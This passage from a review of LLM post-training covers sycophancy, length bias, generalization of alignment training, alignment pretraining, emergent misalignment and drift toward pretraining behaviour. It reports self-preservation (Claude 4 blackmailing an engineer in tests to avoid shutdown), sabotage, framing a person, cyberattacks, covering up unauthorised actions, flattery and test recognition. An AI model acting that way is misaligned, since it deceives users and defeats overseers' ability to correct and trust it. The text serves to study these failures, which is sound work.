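Across several tasks, post-training reduced the branching factor of Llama models by a factor of two to five. The drop could be much larger at the start of a response, for example from 12 to 1.2. But its size depends on the task and on how the text is generated. On science questions, with settings that favour likely tokens, Llama 3 70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its instruction-tuned version had one of 1.28.

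Supervised fine-tuning, like preference training, lowers the branching factor. Yang and colleagues measured models after each stage on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. In a third family of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. The effect of supervised fine-tuning makes sense if the training examples share one style, as LIMA's did by design, because the model learns to open its answers in the same few ways.

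The InstructGPT paper reports a similar effect on a smaller choice. Ouyang and colleagues had models choose between sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic, and measured the uncertainty of the choice in bits, with a maximum of 1. Uncertainty fell from 0.74 for GPT-3 to 0.50 for the supervised model, but was back at 0.74 for InstructGPT, which was trained with pretraining text mixed in.

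Much of the variety lost in fine-tuning was not useful to users. For example, a base model asked for a story may continue with a second request for a story instead of writing one. Models with less varied output are also more dependable. When Yang and colleagues let models choose unlikely tokens more freely, accuracy on science questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the Llama 3 70B base model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its instruction-tuned version. The loss of variety does harm when someone wants ten different stories or a range of opinions.

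The base model seems to retain the wider range of responses, but a few words are enough to narrow it. Yang and colleagues let a small tuned model supply single words wherever a large base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor then dropped too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a doctoral thesis, builds on this with a proposed remedy in which a base model and a tuned model write together. Another remedy is to keep collecting preferences on the model's latest outputs during DPO, which preserved some variety in Yang and colleagues' tests.

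### False statements

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model less truthful, even if every example is correct. Gudibande and colleagues warned that training a model to imitate answers containing facts it didn't learn in pretraining may train it to guess.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the idea in 2024. They first checked which questions a version of Google's PaLM 2 could already answer, and then fine-tuned it on question sets containing different shares of new facts. The model was slow to learn the new facts, and as it learned them it made more mistakes on questions it could answer before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, as did leaving out the new facts. Fine-tuning can add knowledge, as Raghavendra and colleagues showed with recent news, but these results suggest that adding new facts can make a model less accurate about facts it learned earlier.

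Fine-tuning doesn't have to make models less truthful. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 28% of GPT-3's answers were true, compared with 52% of the supervised model's and 71% of InstructGPT's. The smallest InstructGPT, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Refusing to repeat a popular myth is a different skill from recalling an obscure fact, so these scores don't contradict Gekhman's result.

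Scoring in later training and tests also rewards guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 25% chance of being right then earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The 0-or-1 rewards used in reinforcement learning on mathematics have the same flaw. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% sure.

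### Flattery and length

Preference training also teaches a model any bad habits that its judges reward. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In a 2024 study, Sharma and colleagues found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written response that agreed with the user over a correct one. Training on such judgments can therefore reward a model for agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* links sycophancy to overconfidence, because the model adjusts its confidence to suit the user rather than the evidence.

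Judges do not cause every case of a model going along with its user. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe it helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that too few of their training prompts contained false assumptions, and that adding prompts designed to mislead the model would greatly reduce the problem.

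Human and model judges also tend to favour long answers, which explains part of the advantage of preference training in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with Reddit summaries. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. It becomes a problem when judges prefer longer answers whether or not the extra length adds anything. Limiting the difference in length between the answers in each pair, as the Olmo team did for chat, reduces how much the model can learn from length alone.

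It is hard to train away flattery without losing something useful, because an assistant is supposed to do what its user wants. InstructGPT's toxicity scores illustrate the problem, since training made the model better at following instructions both to be polite and to be offensive. An automatic classifier scored toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. When told to be polite and respectful, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.20 and GPT-3 scored 0.23. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.40 and GPT-3 scored 0.29.

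## How far the trained behaviour extends and how long it lasts

A few thousand examples can cover only a tiny part of what users will ask, so an assistant depends on its training carrying over to requests unlike those examples. Instruction-following carries over widely, even to other languages. Good conduct carries over less reliably, and further training can weaken it.

### Other languages and code

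More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it was code. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip tasks outside their expertise, though some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. The model still wrote a story in French about a frog, and it answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3. GPT-3 could already do both with a carefully written prompt, so the training only had to make an answer the usual continuation of a request.

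The evidence for this is a handful of examples. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often the model followed instructions in other languages, but they noticed that it often replied in English. Its answer about the list C in the code function was direct but not quite correct. Even in English, the model did worse when a request contained several conditions, such as ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

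Hewitt and colleagues found that training on poems alone also brought out other kinds of answer, which suggests how the habit of answering could spread. If GPT-3 already gave a French story a higher probability than other answers to a French request, English examples could have made the story the most likely output by making answers in general more likely than further requests. The replies in English also fit this explanation, since the training would have favoured English answers most.

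### What examples leave open

Every example in an instruction-tuning dataset shows an assistant answering a request, whatever the subject. Values are harder to learn from examples than this behaviour, because different values can lead to the same response.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents explaining why an assistant has certain tastes in cheese. One copy's documents attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant might, for example, prefer cream cheese to Brie.

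The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less. The conversations therefore strengthened a value without determining which one, and a developer who looked only at the conversations could not have predicted the difference.

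### Advice, reasons and cases like the test

Anthropic found a more serious version of this problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies. In its tests, the model works on its own with software tools and has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did these things, averaged over the three scenarios, after different kinds of supervised fine-tuning.

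| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the model does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the model also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases of that second kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | not given | 19% |

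Training on thousands of near copies of the test had only a small effect, even though the model behaved well in every one. Examples that also gave the model's reasons worked much better. The most efficient set of examples was also the least like the test. It contained ordinary conversations in which the model advised a user who had to make the difficult choice.

The subject of the conversations can't explain the difference, as the last row shows. Claude produced the advice by drafting each response and then rewriting it to agree more closely with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the advice barely helped. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good conduct than from demonstrations of it. This is plausible, though the rewriting may have improved the responses in other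 ways too.

The researchers also ran an automated audit that looks for misbehaviour in a much broader range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in this audit. Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training followed the newer methods. A good score on a test is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere if the model was trained on near copies of that test.

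Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably, then on a small general set of conversations. In the best case the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. When the researchers converted the documents about the constitution into conversations, the model recalled the material less accurately. They suggest that a model learns more readily from documents because it learned a great deal that way in pretraining.

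Li and colleagues found that training on both documents and conversations works much better than training on either alone. In their test, the model manages a company's email and reads there that the company may replace it. Training on documents about the intended principles and then on short conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents only reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

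The advantage of the documents may shrink with more example conversations. When Li and colleagues increased the number from 1,250 to 80,000, the second Qwen model reached almost zero without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. The test was then too easy to show any remaining difference.

### How general these successes are

Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Part of Lindsey's team now investigates incidents in which Claude models directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

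The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and reported the ones that worked on a limited set of tests. They also found signs that the training had narrow effects. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its safety training applied mainly to a character with that name. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

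Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report wider carry-over for problems that researchers can already measure. They had AI agents devise post-training runs of about half an hour on one GPU to reduce ten failures such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, showing that a small amount of training can have broad effects. But each of the ten failures had public tests for the agents to improve on, and developers have no such tests for misbehaviour nobody has anticipated.

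### Documents about AI in the base model

Since documents can shape what later examples teach, the text about AI already in a base model's training data might do so too. Much of it describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text about AI by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining.

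One version used ordinary web text, and another used text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the aligned action in one version's documents and the misaligned action in the other's. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values.

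The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the questions in the first column but not those in the second.

| Base model's training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, with misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
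| Ordinary, with aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI or adding bad examples, and the effect extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. All four models then went through the same post-training, on the supervised examples from Olmo 3 Instruct and 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The average score on seven tests of ability was 2 to 4 percentage points lower with the aligned documents.

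Unexpectedly, the model that had trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. So pretraining affects the finished assistant, but misaligned documents don't necessarily make it worse.

These results come from multiple-choice questions and one training run per version, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, addresses some of these limitations. It compares three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went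 through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

The effect of the documents weakened as the tests became less like them. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions still came out in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On most of the seven chat tests, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the version trained without them. The version trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents in a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, but worse on blackmail. When the three versions worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

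OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, and that this matters more than which action the AI in the document chooses. They also note that the documents might make a model better at recognising tests, in which case some of the improvement would not extend to ordinary use.

Two differences in training may explain why this result seems to contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's documents explained the principles of a particular character, while most of Tice and colleagues' documents described what some AI did in a scenario. OpenAI also left out conversations demonstrating the intended conduct, and Li and colleagues found that documents had far less effect without them. The OpenAI experiment is therefore good evidence that stories about well-behaved AI are not enough by themselves to produce a well-behaved agent, but weaker evidence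 against using documents to prepare a model for later examples.

### Bad conduct from narrow training

Bad behaviour can also extend beyond the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code. The models then behaved badly in situations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect vanished when users in the training examples gave an innocent reason for wanting insecure code.

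The request made this difference even though the loss is usually computed only on the response. Training raises the probability of the response given the request, so its effect depends on how well the request already explains the response. If the user gives a good reason for wanting insecure code, a well-behaved assistant would provide it, and the model can learn the example without changing much else. Without such a reason, the example fits a careless or malicious assistant better, and according to the persona explanation, this is why the model's behaviour changes more broadly.

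Small training sets can have effects far outside their subject because a few thousand examples can't specify how a model should respond to everything, and the base model's existing associations determine its responses elsewhere. This is useful when training on poems or English instructions leads a model to answer all kinds of requests. But a narrow set can also do broad damage, and a developer who checks each response for harmful statements but ignores the request that prompted it may miss the problem.

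Aligned documents in pretraining do not seem to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested them for this purpose and found no benefit. They consider interventions late in training the best defences so far. One of these applies the lesson of the innocent requests. It adds an instruction to the training prompt that explicitly calls for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent.

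These results may not apply to ordinary instruction tuning, which mixes many subjects. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant bias in a model's activations, while chat fine-tuning mostly does not. But Tice and colleagues cite later work that also found emergent misalignment in realistic post-training.

### The argument that models drift back

A small amount of further fine-tuning can weaken an assistant's trained refusals, even if the new examples are harmless. Pretraining uses far more text than alignment training, and in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference leads a model trained further to keep its fit to the pretraining data at the expense of its fit to the alignment data.

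Like Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measurements, their argument relies on the link between predicting a text and compressing it. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by giving priority to the data that make up most of the total. Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the alignment data, and suppose a small amount of different data is added. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the effects on the two are related roughly by

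(change in compression of D₂) / (change in compression of D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

where the bars stand for the size of a dataset, and the relation leaves out a constant factor. InstructGPT's demonstrations contained about 5.7 million tokens, compared with 300 billion in pretraining, so the ratio is about 52,000. For Olmo 3 Think, with 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens and about 22 billion in its fine-tuning set, it is about 250. By this reasoning, Olmo's fine-tuning should be much harder to disturb.

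Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further. In their experiments, performance fell quickly under further fine-tuning, then levelled off as the model approached its pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, as expected from the argument.

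However, the theorem describes a single model that compresses all the datasets together, so it leaves out much of what happens in training, including the order of the datasets and the learning rate. Fine-tuning usually no longer includes the pretraining text, so the new loss does not reward the model for predicting it. If the model still moves back towards its earlier behaviour, the amount of pretraining data can explain this only indirectly, through its effect on the parameters that fine-tuning starts from.

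Later findings suggest that the timing of training data matters a great deal. Tice and colleagues compared adding about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents throughout pretraining and midtraining with adding 500 million tokens only near the end. In the base models, the later, smaller additions had the larger effect. After post-training, the model given the documents throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one given them only in the last 1% of base-model training. It is hard to explain by volume alone why a tenth of the data had nearly the same effect.

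The experiments on forgetting support the same conclusion. Joshi and colleagues prevented most of the loss by using gentler training settings, with the same amount of pretraining data. Those experiments measured abilities such as programming rather than refusals, but they show that how a developer trains a model can matter as much as the data it was trained on before.

The evidence for a return to pretraining behaviour is stronger in situations that alignment training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude 4's blackmail came from faulty rewards, other parts of post-training or gaps in safety training, and concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of that safety training consisted of chats without tools. When the model had tools and a dramatic scenario, it seems to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in such a story.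 Safety training had not removed the old behaviour in that kind of situation, so no later training was needed to bring it back.

Good conduct can also last through substantial further training. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on versions of a smaller Claude model and found that those trained on documents and high-quality conversations kept their advantage throughout. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it could have reinforced the good conduct. OpenAI's reinforcement learning included no safety training, yet scores on all of its chat tests except blackmail improved as it went on. Its models hadn't been trained to refuse, so this doesn't show that trained refusals would survive. Tice and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They found that the effect of their aligned documents persisted when they fine-tuned the models further on benign data,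 though they measured it with the same kind of two-option questions.
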